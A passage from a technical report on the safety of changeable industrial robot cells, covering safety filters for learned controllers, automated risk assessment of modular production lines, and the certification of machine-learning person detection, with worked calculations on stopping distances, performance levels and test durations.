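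The number of laps is more relevant to a factory, and Method II completed about 19 times as many as classical SSM. But it missed 7% of its planned points. If the bracket robot had to reach four essential points in each cycle and missed them independently at that rate, about a quarter of its cycles would fail. The classical method's result also depends on how close the person was. Under that method the robot averaged only 15% of its normal speed, which would be unusual in a cell where people mostly come and go.

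The safety evidence is weaker than the paper's word "guarantee" suggests. In live tests, h sometimes became negative because the person moved quickly towards the arm. In some of these cases the arm was still moving towards the person because its motors couldn't reverse it immediately. The researchers suggest increasing C to deal with this.

With the paper's values, the arm reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². If a person stands still 0.6 m away, their measured speed and acceleration are zero, so h stays positive up to an arm speed of almost 1 m/s. The classical formula would allow only about 0.13 m/s, because the person might start walking. If they step forward at 1.6 m/s just as the arm approaches at 1 m/s, they meet the arm while it is still moving at about 0.8 m/s. Preventing this would require adding 0.88 m to C, which would remove most of the benefit. Much of the gain in speed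 may come from allowing for less of what people might do next.

The filter ran as a Python program on a PC with a depth camera, which is reasonable for research but isn't a safety-rated system. The program failed to find a solution within its 2-millisecond limit in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. When this happens, the controller repeats its previous command. A single failure hardly matters, because an arm at 1.5 m/s moves only 3 mm in one cycle. But a safety function would need evidence that such failures can't occur many times in a row, for example when a person's sudden movement makes the calculation harder.

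### Learned control on a motor line

Kim and colleagues (April 2026) studied adaptive controllers in a real factory. Two robot arms at the Neuromeka plant in Pohang inserted cables into electric motors and soldered them, a job people had previously done by hand. The motors lay in random positions, the cables bent, and each cable had less than a millimetre of clearance. The researchers trained each learned controller on less than 20 minutes of data. A conventional program set the order of the tasks and handled the predictable movements.

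Working without a fence, the arms made 108 motors in just over five hours, and 322 of 324 soldering operations succeeded. The arms took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. The short training time may be the most attractive result for a factory that wants frequent changes.

A 3D laser sensor and a neural network were used to detect people. The arms slowed to 70% of normal speed if the network detected someone near the table, and stopped if the person was in the inner zone. In the replay described earlier, these fixed zones added 9% to production time compared with running without interventions, and the moving stop zones added 11%. Moving zones therefore had no advantage over fixed zones in this cell, although the fixed zones relied partly on slow contact being harmless.

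The 11% may also be too low, because the calculation assumed that an arm stops within 10 milliseconds. Stopping that fast from 1 m/s would require braking 20 times as hard as the bracket robot does. If stopping took 100 milliseconds, each zone would have to extend at least 18 cm further at the assumed human speed of 2 m/s.

The monitor wasn't safety-rated. Kim and colleagues describe it as a research prototype and leave certification to future work. It also reverses the usual division of labour, because the part that checks the learned controllers is itself a neural network. Its stop threshold was 0.1% of the inner zone, or about nine 5 cm cubes by the paper's dimensions. A hand and forearm would probably exceed this, but a few fingertips might not. Five hours without a reported injury can't show that the monitor meets PL d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours on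 average.

### Does only the filter need certifying?

Supporters of these methods often argue that only the checking part needs certification, so the rest can change freely. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) partly supports this. It describes how to contain complex functions that were not developed to the usual aerospace standards, but it requires the containment system's components to meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. For a robot cell, those components would include the filter's program, the sensors, the computer and everything needed to stop the arm.

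Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the aim as separating a controller's capability from its authority over the machine. They also warn that a failure at any boundary, such as the one between the sensor data and the model of the surroundings, can invalidate guarantees made elsewhere. The following table applies this to the bracket cell.

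| What the filter relies on | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The sensors locate every person within a known error and delay | A new fixture hides the operator |
| People move no faster than assumed | The filter assumes 1.6 m/s, but a hand reaches in at 2 m/s |
| The arm brakes as the model predicts | A heavier part or a worn brake |
| The model includes the tool, the part and anything that could trap someone | A sharper gripper or a moved fixture |
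| The filter finishes its calculation in time | Another program overloads the same computer |
| Every command passes through the filter | A service mode sends commands directly to the motors |

An ordinary camera could therefore undermine a certified filter. The certified 3D sensors described earlier could supply better evidence if they provide the measurements the filter needs. For example, a filter that uses a person's acceleration needs more than a signal that somebody is present.

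Even if all the hardware is safety-rated, the filter's proof may not hold when the robot carries a heavier load than the filter assumes. Suppose the operator is 1 m from the bracket robot. If the filter assumes braking at 5 m/s², it permits a speed of 1.03 m/s. But the robot has picked up the heavier part and brakes at only 2.5 m/s², so the correct limit is about 0.62 m/s. If the operator walks towards it, the arm could still be moving at between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s when they meet, depending on how much of the 0.3 m allowance is left. The filter would record no error, because the speed it calculated in every cycle would be safe for a robot with the lighter load.

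An unmodelled tool can be just as dangerous. For a trapped hand, SARA shield permits 0.49 joules of contact energy from a blunt tool but only 0.02 joules from an edge. The arm in that study had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg at the point of contact, so these limits correspond to roughly 0.48 and 0.10 m/s. If a factory fits a gripper with an exposed edge and nobody updates the model, the filter permits about 24 times the energy allowed for an edge.

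Kim and colleagues used the same energy limits for their motor cell. They calculated maximum energies of 0.295 joules for one arm and 0.167 joules for the other, both below the limit for a hand. But they assumed blunt contact with a hand that could move away, and one of the arms carried a soldering iron. If the iron's tip trapped a hand and the limit for an edge applied, even the lower figure would be eight times too high. The iron could also burn a hand even if the arm stayed within the energy limit.

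The filter can only block actions that its safety condition covers. An adaptive controller might open the gripper during a fast swing and throw the bracket out of the cell, even while the arm kept a safe distance from everyone. The integrator could prevent this with a separate safety function that lets the gripper open only above the fixture or the conveyor. Such rules have to come from the risk assessment, because the learned controller may arrive at dangerous actions that no programmer would have written.

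Certifying only the filter is therefore enough if the sensors, the robot model, the computer and the stop are already safety-rated, and the assumptions cover the new task. The factory could then retrain the controller overnight or let it choose a new path for every bracket, and the integrator wouldn't have to prove anything about the new version's motion. Because the learned controller would have no safety function, the EU's stricter procedures for self-evolving safety functions probably wouldn't apply to it.

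The cell can check some assumptions while it runs. The robot could lift each part slowly and estimate its weight from the motor currents before the filter permits full speed. A coded connector on the gripper could select the matching model from those the integrator has validated. Both signals would need to be as reliable as the stop. If the gripper had no valid code, the arm would remain at a standstill until someone had measured the gripper, assessed its edges and added it to the filter's model.

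## Automatic safety checks of a changed cell

A dynamic zone can follow the arm along a new path, but it can't assess a new machine. Connecting a washing station to the bracket cell, removing the conveyor or swapping two stations may create hazards unrelated to how close people are to the arm. Somebody has to assess the new arrangement, and several research groups want software to do most of that work.

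They start with a line built from modules, each a complete machine with its own safeguards and CE mark. The modules stay as their makers approved them and the rules for combining them stay fixed, but the factory may change which modules it connects and in what order. Each maker is responsible for its module and for a machine-readable description of it, while whoever combines the modules is responsible for the finished line.

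### Why approved modules don't add up

Pilz (2019), which makes safety controllers, warns that two modules with CE marks don't automatically form a line that qualifies for one, because new dependencies can arise where they meet. In *Safety on modular machines*, Popper, Blügel and colleagues (2018) explain that the factory becomes the manufacturer of the whole line if the modules work together in production and an event in one can cause a hazard in another. Otherwise, the modules' separate approvals are enough. The factory could become the manufacturer in this way with the mobile robot in the bracket cell.

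The number of arrangements that a factory would need to have assessed in advance grows quickly as it adds modules. A factory with ten different modules can place five in a row in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways, but it can place one module directly after another in only 10 × 9 = 90 ways. If no hazard depends on three or more modules at once, checking the places where modules meet is enough, and it is much less work than checking whole lines. These checks would not cover a module that the factory buys later.

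### From connection to release

Popper and colleagues propose a procedure that begins when someone connects a new module:

1. The module identifies itself over the network and sends a table of contents for its description.
2. The software works out which modules are next to each other and reads their safety profiles, the parts of the descriptions that cover safety functions.
3. It checks whether signals between the modules arrive quickly enough for every safety function.
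4. It compares the performance level (PL) that each safety function needs with the one the modules provide. The required level can depend on the process and the workpiece as well as on the modules.
5. If everything matches, it generates the risk assessment and the declaration of conformity. It also sends each safety controller a key that lists the sensors and actuators involved.
6. The controllers check that they can reach these devices, add the measured signal times and send the key back. The software then releases the line.

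If a profile is missing or out of date, a qualified person has to assess the line. The software stores the result, so nobody has to repeat the work if the same arrangement comes up again.

The fourth step has to add up PFH values as well as compare grades. Suppose a light curtain on the washing station has to stop the bracket robot at PL d. The station's part of the chain has a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the robot's part 5 × 10⁻⁷, so each part reaches PL d. Together they have a PFH of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. The descriptions must therefore contain the PFH values.

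### What SmartFactoryKL showed

SmartFactoryKL, a non-profit research factory in Kaiserslautern, Germany, developed this procedure with Bosch Rexroth, Pilz, the certification company TÜV SÜD and others. It presented the idea at the Hannover trade fair in April 2018. A small driverless vehicle carried workpieces between stations and automatically joined the emergency-stop circuit of whichever line it approached. According to DFKI's *Modular safety concept increases flexibility in plant conversion* (2018), cloud software compared each new arrangement with those already known to be safe. But the head of SmartFactoryKL described the automatic certification as a conceptual demonstration.

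A year later, the partners added a way to assess arrangements that nobody had stored. *Smart Safety* (Burchardt, Sprenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the maker gives each module a decision tree covering its possible states. One station had a robot that moved at up to 4 m/s, a conveyor, a safety door and a gate for passing workpieces to the next station. On its own, the station was safe in only two combinations of settings. If the station leaves the permitted range, the software withdraws the station's release and shuts it down.

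The tree passed five other combinations to an "interface agent", a program that checks whether the neighbouring module removes the risk. This second check is needed because the station has to open its gate to hand over a workpiece, which exposes moving parts, and the docking station next to it may run its belts by itself only when they are empty. If the software released only states that were safe for each module alone, no workpiece could leave the station.

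For the handover, the agent checks that the two conveyors fit together and run at compatible speeds. At the other end of the docking station, a camera checks whether the driverless vehicle has parked the right way round. A light on the vehicle flashes until the check is complete, and the belt may move only after that.

The demonstration showed that modules can exchange safety data and hold back a conveyor, but it hardly tested whether software can identify a new way for someone to get hurt. DFKI's *HM 2019* (2019) describes the danger of a workpiece carrier falling off the belt and disrupting production. Burchardt and colleagues left out the vehicle's risks to people, reasoning that its own design dealt with them. A tunnel at the docking station also prevented anyone from reaching into the next module. Neither white paper gives error rates or the time saved.

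### Looking for an earlier approval that covers the new cell

Another approach is to reuse the reasoning behind an old approval. *Model-based Approach for the Automation and Acceleration of the CE-Conformity Process* (Siegert, Krispin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a database of approved configurations with their hazards, safeguards, drawings and the standards that applied. A program called a reasoner looks for an approved configuration whose hazards include all those of the new one, and whose safeguards are still in place.

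Suppose the factory starts buying brackets with smooth edges and removes the brush from the bracket cell. This eliminates the brush's hazards and adds no new ones, while the arm's hazards remain as originally assessed. The scanner, fence and fixture haven't changed, and the integrator had sized the protective field for the arm's fastest swing. The old approval covers the new cell, so the factory only has to check that the brush was removed properly and update the documents.

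Removing a module can also remove a safeguard. If the brush's housing had also closed a gap in the fence, for example, removing it would let people reach the arm from the side. The reasoner therefore checks whether any removed part belonged to a safeguard.

Now suppose the factory keeps the brush and adds two modules. One has a slide that pushes finished brackets 35 cm out of its housing. Its maker approved it assuming open floor in front. The other is a washing station with a plain steel wall facing the slide. The factory places the modules 60 cm apart, enough room for a person to stand between them. When the slide extends, the gap shrinks to 25 cm. ISO 13854, the standard on gaps to prevent crushing, sets a minimum of 50 cm for the body.

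Neither module's list of hazards includes crushing someone against the other module, so comparing the two lists does not reveal this hazard. Siegert and colleagues add a simulation for such cases. A digital person moves around a model of the machine in ways likely to cause injury, and the software calculates the collision forces. The simulation could detect the shrinking gap if the model included both modules in the right places. But the researchers stress that their tools can prove that a configuration is unsafe but not that it is safe, so a safety expert has to make a final check.

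Their own example was a modular robot on a driverless vehicle. An engineer added three modules to the robot. Nothing in the database covered the result, so the robot needed a conventional assessment. When a worker later removed one module, the reasoner found that the previous approval was sufficient. The method worked for a removal and for a return to a known design, but not for the addition. A factory could therefore have its largest configuration approved first, although it would have to pay for safeguards that the smaller ones may not need.

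The researchers expected considerable time savings but hadn't measured any. They also note that a stored configuration is useful only while the standards behind it remain valid. Their example of a stored standard is the 2012 German edition of ISO 10218-2, which the 2025 edition has since replaced. A factory with hundreds of stored configurations would have to review them whenever such a standard changed.

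### Certificates with conditions

The maker of a module can't know what will stand next to it, but can specify what the module needs from its surroundings. A conditional safety certificate states these needs in a form that software can evaluate. The certificate is valid for a given level of safety if other modules provide the required guarantees and measurements during operation confirm the required facts. An expert writes and checks these conditions during development, and the software only has to determine whether they hold.

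The certificate for the slide might allow three modes:

| Condition | What the slide may do |
|---|---|
| At least 85 cm of free space in front | Extend fully |
| Less space, but a neighbouring module guarantees at PL d that nobody can be in the gap | Extend fully while the guarantee holds |
| Neither | Stay retracted |

The 85 cm is the slide's 35 cm travel plus the 50 cm minimum gap. With the washing station 60 cm away and no guarantee, the software would release the line with the slide retracted, and an operator would have to unload the brackets by hand. The factory could restore full operation by moving the station another 25 cm away, or by adding a light curtain that stops the slide when someone enters the gap.

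The software can check the conditions reliably only if its data about the cell is correct. If a technician enters a gap of 85 cm but places the station at 60 cm, the software will release a line that can crush someone. To prevent this, the factory could bolt the modules to fixed points on the floor or measure the gap with a safety-rated sensor.

Peter Liggesmeyer and Mario Trapp proposed a related combination of modular safety verification and checks during operation. According to Etz's review in *Flexible Safety Systems* (2024), they concluded that the science of the time couldn't fully support self-configuring factories. Conditions can cover a missing guarantee or a gap that is too small, but only if the maker thought to include them.

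### Changing the safety configuration of a running line

After someone approves a new arrangement, its sensors and controllers still need the right settings. In a doctoral thesis at TU Wien, Etz proposes a system that finds all connected safety devices, helps an engineer create a configuration and sends it to the devices in the right order. The system combines a network that guarantees delivery times with a common data format and a protocol for safety messages, so devices from different makers can work together.

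One planned use is a portable control panel with an emergency-stop button. Outside the cell, the button is grey and has no effect. When an operator carries the panel into the cell and confirms the connection, the system adds the button to the cell's safety functions and lights it up. Without the light, someone might press an unconnected button in an emergency. Other examples include a lathe that an operator can load by hand or combine with a robot.

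Etz requires the system to detect a new device within 10 seconds and activate a new configuration within 1 second. Messages may take up to half a second, which would be much too slow for some functions. If the stop signal from the bracket cell's scanner took that long, the protective field would have to be about 1.55 m deeper.

The system can switch between stored configurations on request, but a safety engineer has to mark each new one as verified and validated. Etz considers fully automatic deployment "unthinkable" at present.

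Etz evaluated the design by working through 46 scenarios on paper. The design supported 37 directly, and the other nine required changes. Only fragments of the system existed, because suitable network equipment had just become available and no safety devices yet supported the chosen protocol. Etz planned to build a demonstrator and then test the system in the university's pilot factory.

### Software that helps with the risk assessment

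CARA (Computer-Aided Risk Assessment), the most practical of these tools, is a Fraunhofer IPA program that helps people find and reduce mechanical hazards, but it doesn't release a cell for operation. The user first imports a 3D model of the cell and the robot's movements (El-Shamouty, Sompura and Jacobs, 2024, *CARA*). CARA then calculates which places both a person and the robot could reach, and estimates the force and pressure of a collision there. The user rates each risk and chooses safeguards, CARA recommends safety distances, and the user runs the analysis again.

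In one example, two robots and a person assemble car wheels. CARA's analysis showed that the pointed screwdriving tool could injure a finger or hand, so the user added fences and a light curtain. The curtain was too close to the robots, and CARA marked the hazards behind it as not reduced. Moving the curtain back would have forced the operator to stretch while loading parts. Running the robots slowly all the time would have shortened the distance needed between them and the curtain. The user instead added a laser scanner that slows the robots only when someone approaches. CARA calculated the consequences of each choice, but a person had to weigh the operator's posture against the robots' speed.

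DENSO, the Japanese company that helped develop CARA, compared several robot cells designed with and without it and reported that it cut the effort of assessing and reducing risks by over 55%. Fraunhofer IPA's *#5 CARA* gives a similar figure, 54%, based on customer reports. These are the only measured savings among the methods in this section, but DENSO isn't neutral, and the paper doesn't give the number of cells or the hours spent.

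The proportion of time saved on a whole change would be smaller than this figure. In the earlier example of a new path, safety work took eight of the 12 hours. If half of those eight went into the assessment, CARA would save about 2.2 hours, or 18% of the total. The physical tests would take as long as before.

CARA was also limited to mechanical hazards from stationary robots. The 2024 version might not have found the crushing point, because the slide that created it isn't a robot. Fraunhofer IPA planned to extend CARA to conveyors and mobile robots with arms. Another institute, Fraunhofer IFF, is working on an assistant inside the robot's own control software, which its *Robot Programming* describes as a planned demonstrator.

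### Checking a robot's own plan before it acts

In the methods described so far, a person changes the line and software checks the result. In RoboSAPIENS, the EU project on self-adapting robots mentioned earlier, the robot's software also proposes the change. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) explains the cycle the project uses, MAPLE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan, legitimate, execute and knowledge. An older cycle, MAPE-K, went straight from planning to execution.

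One of the project's robots takes apart used laptops. If a screw won't come out, the cycle could run like this:

1. **Monitor:** The robot's sensors show that the screw hasn't moved.
2. **Analyse:** The software compares the readings with earlier cases and concludes that the screw is stuck.
3. **Plan:** It proposes pressing harder or using another tool.
4. **Legitimate:** It tests the proposal against the safety requirements, for example in a simulation.
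5. **Execute:** The robot carries out the plan only if it passes.

All five steps use a shared store of knowledge, and the software adds the outcome to it. Suppose the plan raises the pressing force from 80 to 160 newtons. The limit used earlier for the back of a pinned hand is 140 newtons, so the fourth step should reject the plan unless something keeps people's hands away. The project also places a separate checker between the cycle and the robot, because the simulation may have relied on a false assumption, for example that nobody was near the table.

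The safety filters in the previous section check every motion against a fixed condition. The "legitimate" step can cover a broader change, such as a new tool, but its result depends on how good the tests are. *UAMTERS* (2026) uses mutation analysis to measure this. Engineers introduce faults into the robot's software and count how many the tests detect. If they introduce 100 faults and the tests detect 92, the tests need improvement. But even a perfect score doesn't show that the tests would detect kinds of fault that nobody thought to introduce.

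The project began in January 2024, and its published results still mostly cover parts of the cycle. In July 2025, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as in an early phase. A month later, engineers still planned to equip one of its mobile robots with MAPLE-K, according to *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025). Fraunhofer IFF's body-part trial, described earlier, also needed further validation in factories.

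*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial in which 16 people who work on the project's four robots used a language model to list what could be uncertain about a robot's behaviour. They rated the tool's usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The trial tested this design aid but not the cycle itself. PAL Robotics, one of the partners, describes the goal as robots that verify their own adaptations without costly recertification. None of these publications reports a factory where the complete cycle has replaced a person's approval.

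### Hazards that no description contains

The main objection to all these methods is that a hazard may exist only when machines are combined. Suppose the washing station uses a flammable solvent and keeps the vapour at a level that is safe in a room without sparks. The brush throws sparks when it touches steel, which is harmless in an ordinary workshop. Side by side, the two could start a fire. If the machines' descriptions contain only speeds, gaps and performance levels, every comparison will succeed despite the fire risk.

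The software could refuse any combination that the makers haven't explicitly permitted. This is the safest option, but it excludes most of the new arrangements the factory wanted the software for. A simulation can search for hazards that aren't on any list, but one that models only moving parts won't reveal a fire. Makers could add sparks, vapours, heat and radiation to their descriptions, and could add an entry for each newly discovered hazard, but the first factory to encounter a hazard would still be unprotected.

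Strict rules during operation can limit the damage from an incomplete assessment. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, in *2.6 Handling change during operation*, tested a manufacturing robot that stopped whenever something unexpected happened. They found that conservative safety rules protected people even in situations the analysis had missed, but caused many interruptions. However, stopping the robot wouldn't put out a solvent fire, and the most dangerous situations arose during and after emergency stops, for example when the robot stopped with a load above a place where someone might be.

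Human experts overlook hazards too. El-Shamouty and colleagues say it is easy to miss that people can reach around a guard, and Siegert and colleagues think software could eventually do better than an expert. They may be right, but neither group compared experts and software on the same cells. A useful trial would give both a set of cells with known hazards and count the hazards each missed.

Software that misses fewer hazards than an expert could still put more people at risk if it made changes much more frequent. Suppose an expert misses a serious hazard in 2% of changes and the software in 1%. A factory that makes five changes a year with the expert would create an unsafe arrangement about once every ten years, while one that makes 50 changes a year with the software would create one about every two years. An error in a module's description would also affect every factory that uses the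 module, whereas an expert's mistake usually affects only one.

### Who signs when software releases the line

In SmartFactoryKL's concept, the cloud service produces the declaration of conformity, but the factory is still the legal manufacturer of the linked line. Burchardt and colleagues argue that a digital signature should be enough, because the Machinery Directive doesn't explicitly require paper. This would save printing and filing, but it doesn't change who is responsible if the assessment is wrong. Siegert and colleagues note that the law doesn't require the signer to have any particular qualification. A production manager could therefore sign an automatically generated risk assessment without being able to judge it.

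The legally simplest solution is for an integrator to assess a limited set of modules and arrangements and sign a declaration that all of them are safe before any change is made. The software then only has to check whether the current line belongs to the set. Because the integrator planned these changes, they shouldn't count as substantial modifications. If the factory wants an arrangement outside the set, the software can prepare the assessment, but a safety engineer has to review it before someone signs the declaration. This saves some of the engineer's time, but the factory may still have to wait for an appointment.

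Letting software assess an unforeseen arrangement and start the line by itself is much harder to justify. The software would then decide whether people were protected, so the factory would need evidence that it was reliable, as it does for the scanner. Burchardt and colleagues acknowledge that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, expressly advises against artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration for safety functions at SIL 2 and above, such as the bracket cell's stop function. Their own concept deliberately sets aside a strict reading of the standards.

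Certifiers have taken part in this research. TÜV SÜD employees co-wrote both SmartFactoryKL white papers, and certification bodies joined the workshops for Etz's project, where discussions suggested that the technical challenges were greater than the legal obstacles. But none of these projects reports that a certifier or public authority has accepted a release by software in place of a responsible person's approval. In KAN's *Demonstration of safety on digitally networked machines and installations in transformable factories*, experts from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety point out that existing standards assume a fully configured system before acceptance. A factory that wants to rearrange its modules within a day should therefore ask the integrator to approve as many pairings as possible in advance, and use the software to block all the others.

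## Machine learning inside the safety function

The last of the five ways to allow more change puts a trained model into the safety function, usually to recognise people in camera images. The approval fixes the model, the cameras and the conditions under which they must work. Within those conditions, the people, parts, vehicles and pallets in view may vary. The maker of the detection system is responsible for the model and the data used to develop it. The integrator is responsible for the camera positions and the rest of the cell, and the factory for maintaining conditions such as the lighting.

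### Telling a person from a pallet

The scanner in the bracket cell stops the arm whenever anything is in its protective field. Suppose a driverless vehicle delivers raw brackets every ten minutes and spends 30 seconds in the field each time. The arm then stands still for 5% of the shift, even if nobody is nearby.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a system meant to avoid such stops. The researchers set up a robot arm in a laboratory with three ceiling cameras. The arm should stop for a person but keep working beside a vehicle, which has its own safeguards for people. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* presents a prototype with the same aim.

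Recognising objects could also make zones smaller. A dynamic zone that treats a pallet 1 m from the bracket robot as a possible person limits the arm to 1.03 m/s until someone removes the pallet. If the system recognises the pallet, the arm only has to avoid hitting it.

A system trained to recognise people would also reduce the work of introducing new products, because technicians wouldn't have to add a model of every new bracket. They have to do this with the 3D monitoring system described earlier because it may treat an unfamiliar bracket as a possible person.

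However, the learned system stops the robot only after recognising a person, so if recognition fails, the robot keeps moving towards them. The 3D system ignores an object only after recognising it as harmless, so the same failure causes an unnecessary stop.

### Why a missed person fits neither kind of fault

PFH calculations account for parts that fail at random, and careful development reduces mistakes that someone can find and correct. A trained model can miss a person even when all the hardware works and the program runs exactly as its developers wrote it. In that case the cause lies in the many numbers adjusted during training, so there is no faulty line of code to repair.

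There is also no complete specification to test against. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down what a person looks like in every possible image. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore treat the training data as the closest thing to a specification. If the data include no images of people in fire-protection suits, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading the code.

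They identified three situations in which common detection software can fail. A person may be partly hidden, for example by a box they are carrying, or in an unusual pose, such as bending down to tie a shoe, or wearing something that changes their outline. A model trained mostly on daytime images may also perform worse in night-shift lighting.

An average error rate can hide such weaknesses. Suppose a system misses one person in 100,000 entries, and every miss involves someone in a protective suit. If people in suits account for one entry in 1,000, the system misses one in 100 of them, so a maintenance worker who wears a suit all day has far less protection than the average suggests.

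In their bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) argue that the machinery standards assume identical inputs always produce identical outputs, and that learned systems may not behave this way. However, a model that no longer changes can easily give the same output for the same image. The problem is that a camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice, and nobody can tell from one correct result how the model will treat a slightly different image.

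A related objection appears in a Computer & Automation interview with the safety company Pilz. Every reaction of a safety system needs a justification, but engineers can't fully trace how a complex model reaches its decisions.

### Combining several images

Kurzidem and colleagues tested their detection software on 2,520 images with 7,532 marked people. It missed 1,897 of the people, about 25%. They had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were completely covered, so this figure isn't an estimate of the miss rate during an ordinary shift.

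Their target was PL b, which permits fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The scanner's stop in the bracket cell needs PL d, whose limit is ten times lower. To reach PL b, they considered combining nine consecutive images, so that the system fails only if it misses the person in all nine. If the misses are independent, the probability of nine misses is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵.

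The researchers point out that this works only if the misses are independent, which is unlikely. At 30 images per second, nine images cover 0.3 seconds. Someone tying a shoe may hold nearly the same pose for ten seconds, or 300 images. If the model misses them in the first image, it will probably miss them in most of the others.

The calculation also compares a probability for each group of nine images, 4 × 10⁻⁶, with the limit for PL b, which applies to an hour of operation. At 30 images per second, an hour contains 12,000 such groups. Even if all misses were independent, about once every 20 hours the system would miss a person who stayed in view for a whole group. It would have to combine 15 images to get below the limit for PL b, and 17 for PL d.

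Combining images also increases the reaction time, because the zone calculation must allow for a person recognised only in the last image. An extra 0.3 seconds would increase the protective separation distance for the bracket robot's fast swing from 1.32 m to about 2.25 m. The learned system would then avoid stops for vehicles but need a much larger zone for people.

### Three million hours without a failure

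A more direct approach is to run the system for a long time and count its dangerous failures. Suppose these occur at a constant average rate of p per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

e^(−pT)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p per hour, the test must be long enough that a system with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing without a failure. For a test of T hours, this requires e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, so T must be at least about 3/p. For PL d, p is 10⁻⁶ and the test takes about three million hours.

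| Target | Upper limit per hour | Hours without a dangerous failure | One cell, running continuously | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years | 1.1 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,425 years | 34 years |

If one dangerous failure occurs during the test for PL d, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. The detection system also has to share the limit with the rest of the safety function. In the bracket cell, the safety controller and the robot's stop function already use 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which leaves 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ for detecting people. Showing that the detection system meets this lower limit takes about 3.8 million hours without a dangerous failure.

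The Korean motor factory had five hours without a dangerous failure. By the same formula, the dangerous failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per hour, which is 600,000 times the limit for PL d.

Scanner makers can calculate a PFH from the known failure rates of electronic parts, so they don't have to test for centuries. They can also measure the conditions for detection, such as how much light a dark trouser leg reflects. There is no comparably reliable way to calculate how often a trained model will miss a person.

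A long test must also be representative to be useful. Three million hours with the same 20 workers in the same clothes would show little about how well the system detects a new colleague in a protective suit. Testers can shorten the test by skipping the time when nobody is near the arm. If the operator enters the bracket cell's field once a minute, three million hours contain 180 million entries. At ten seconds each, these would still fill 500,000 hours of recordings, or 57 years. Replaying the same recordings doesn't help, because the test needs new situations.

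Kurzidem and colleagues accept that tests alone can't provide enough evidence, and suggest also examining general properties of the model. For example, developers could require that a very small disturbance in clear images causes no more than 0.01% new errors. Meeting this requirement would be useful evidence that the model isn't sensitive to camera noise, but it wouldn't show that the model recognises someone in an unfamiliar uniform.

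### Second sensors, motion detection and fixed conditions

The test could be much shorter if another safeguard caught most of the model's misses. Suppose two detection systems each miss one person in 1,000 entries. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million entries. But if 10% of each system's misses are shared with the other, both miss the person about once in 10,000 entries, which is 100 times as often.

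The three ceiling cameras in the Fraunhofer laboratory help when a box hides someone from one camera, because another may still have a clear view. They help less when the same model analyses all three images and may not recognise a person in a protective suit. Using a different model for each camera would be better, but models trained on the same images may have the same weaknesses. A sensor that works differently, such as an ultrasonic one, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

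Kurzidem and colleagues also added conventional motion detection, which needs no training. It can respond to a person in a strange suit as soon as they walk. But if a technician kneels motionless beside the fixture, the model may not recognise the pose, and the motion detection has nothing to detect. Both methods use the same cameras, so darkness or a dirty lens could disable both.

Motion detection and laser scanners also have limits as a conventional fallback, because they respond to a driverless vehicle as well as to a person. If either can always stop the arm, the arm will still stop for every delivery. If the learned model can override them, it becomes the only protection whenever it classifies an object as a vehicle.

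As a compromise, the vehicle could report its position through a safety-rated signal. The scanner would ignore only the space the vehicle occupies, and the model would detect people hidden there or walking close beside it. If the vehicle is present 5% of the time, the arm would depend on the model alone for only 150,000 hours in three million hours of cell operation. An assessor would have to accept this reasoning, which fails if people are especially likely to approach during a delivery, for example to help unload.

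Restricting the operating conditions reduces the number of situations the maker has to test. Kurzidem and colleagues call these conditions the operational design domain. Theirs covers trained workers indoors who walk at up to 1.6 m/s, move their hands at up to 2 m/s and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It also covers factors such as lighting, temperature and particles in the air. A factory could narrow the conditions further by installing constant lighting and requiring everyone to wear the same type of high-visibility vest.

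The cell must then detect when a condition no longer holds. A safety-rated light sensor could stop the arm if a lamp failed, but it is harder to guarantee that every visitor wears a vest, especially if the model must also recognise people without one. A factory could therefore change its products more freely, but some other changes that seem harmless would need a safety assessment, such as new work clothes, different lamps or larger boxes.

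### Models that keep learning

Developers can train a model, freeze it and then submit it for approval. Its parameters no longer change, so a checksum can show that the cell is running the version they tested. A model that continues to learn during operation may behave differently from one day to the next. If its approval depended on three million hours of testing, those hours apply only to an earlier version.

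Further learning after several near misses could, for example, make the model better at recognising people who are kneeling but worse at recognising people behind boxes. The cell would have difficulty detecting this decline, because when the model misses someone, the cell usually has no other evidence that a person was there.

The factory can still use its experience without letting the model change by itself. It can collect difficult images for the maker to use in training a new version, which the maker then tests and submits for approval while the old version keeps running. The maker should keep all the earlier difficult cases in the test, so that correcting one weakness doesn't bring back another. However, the old version's test hours don't automatically count for the new one, so frequent updates would need evidence that can be gathered faster.

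### The EU rule on self-evolving behaviour

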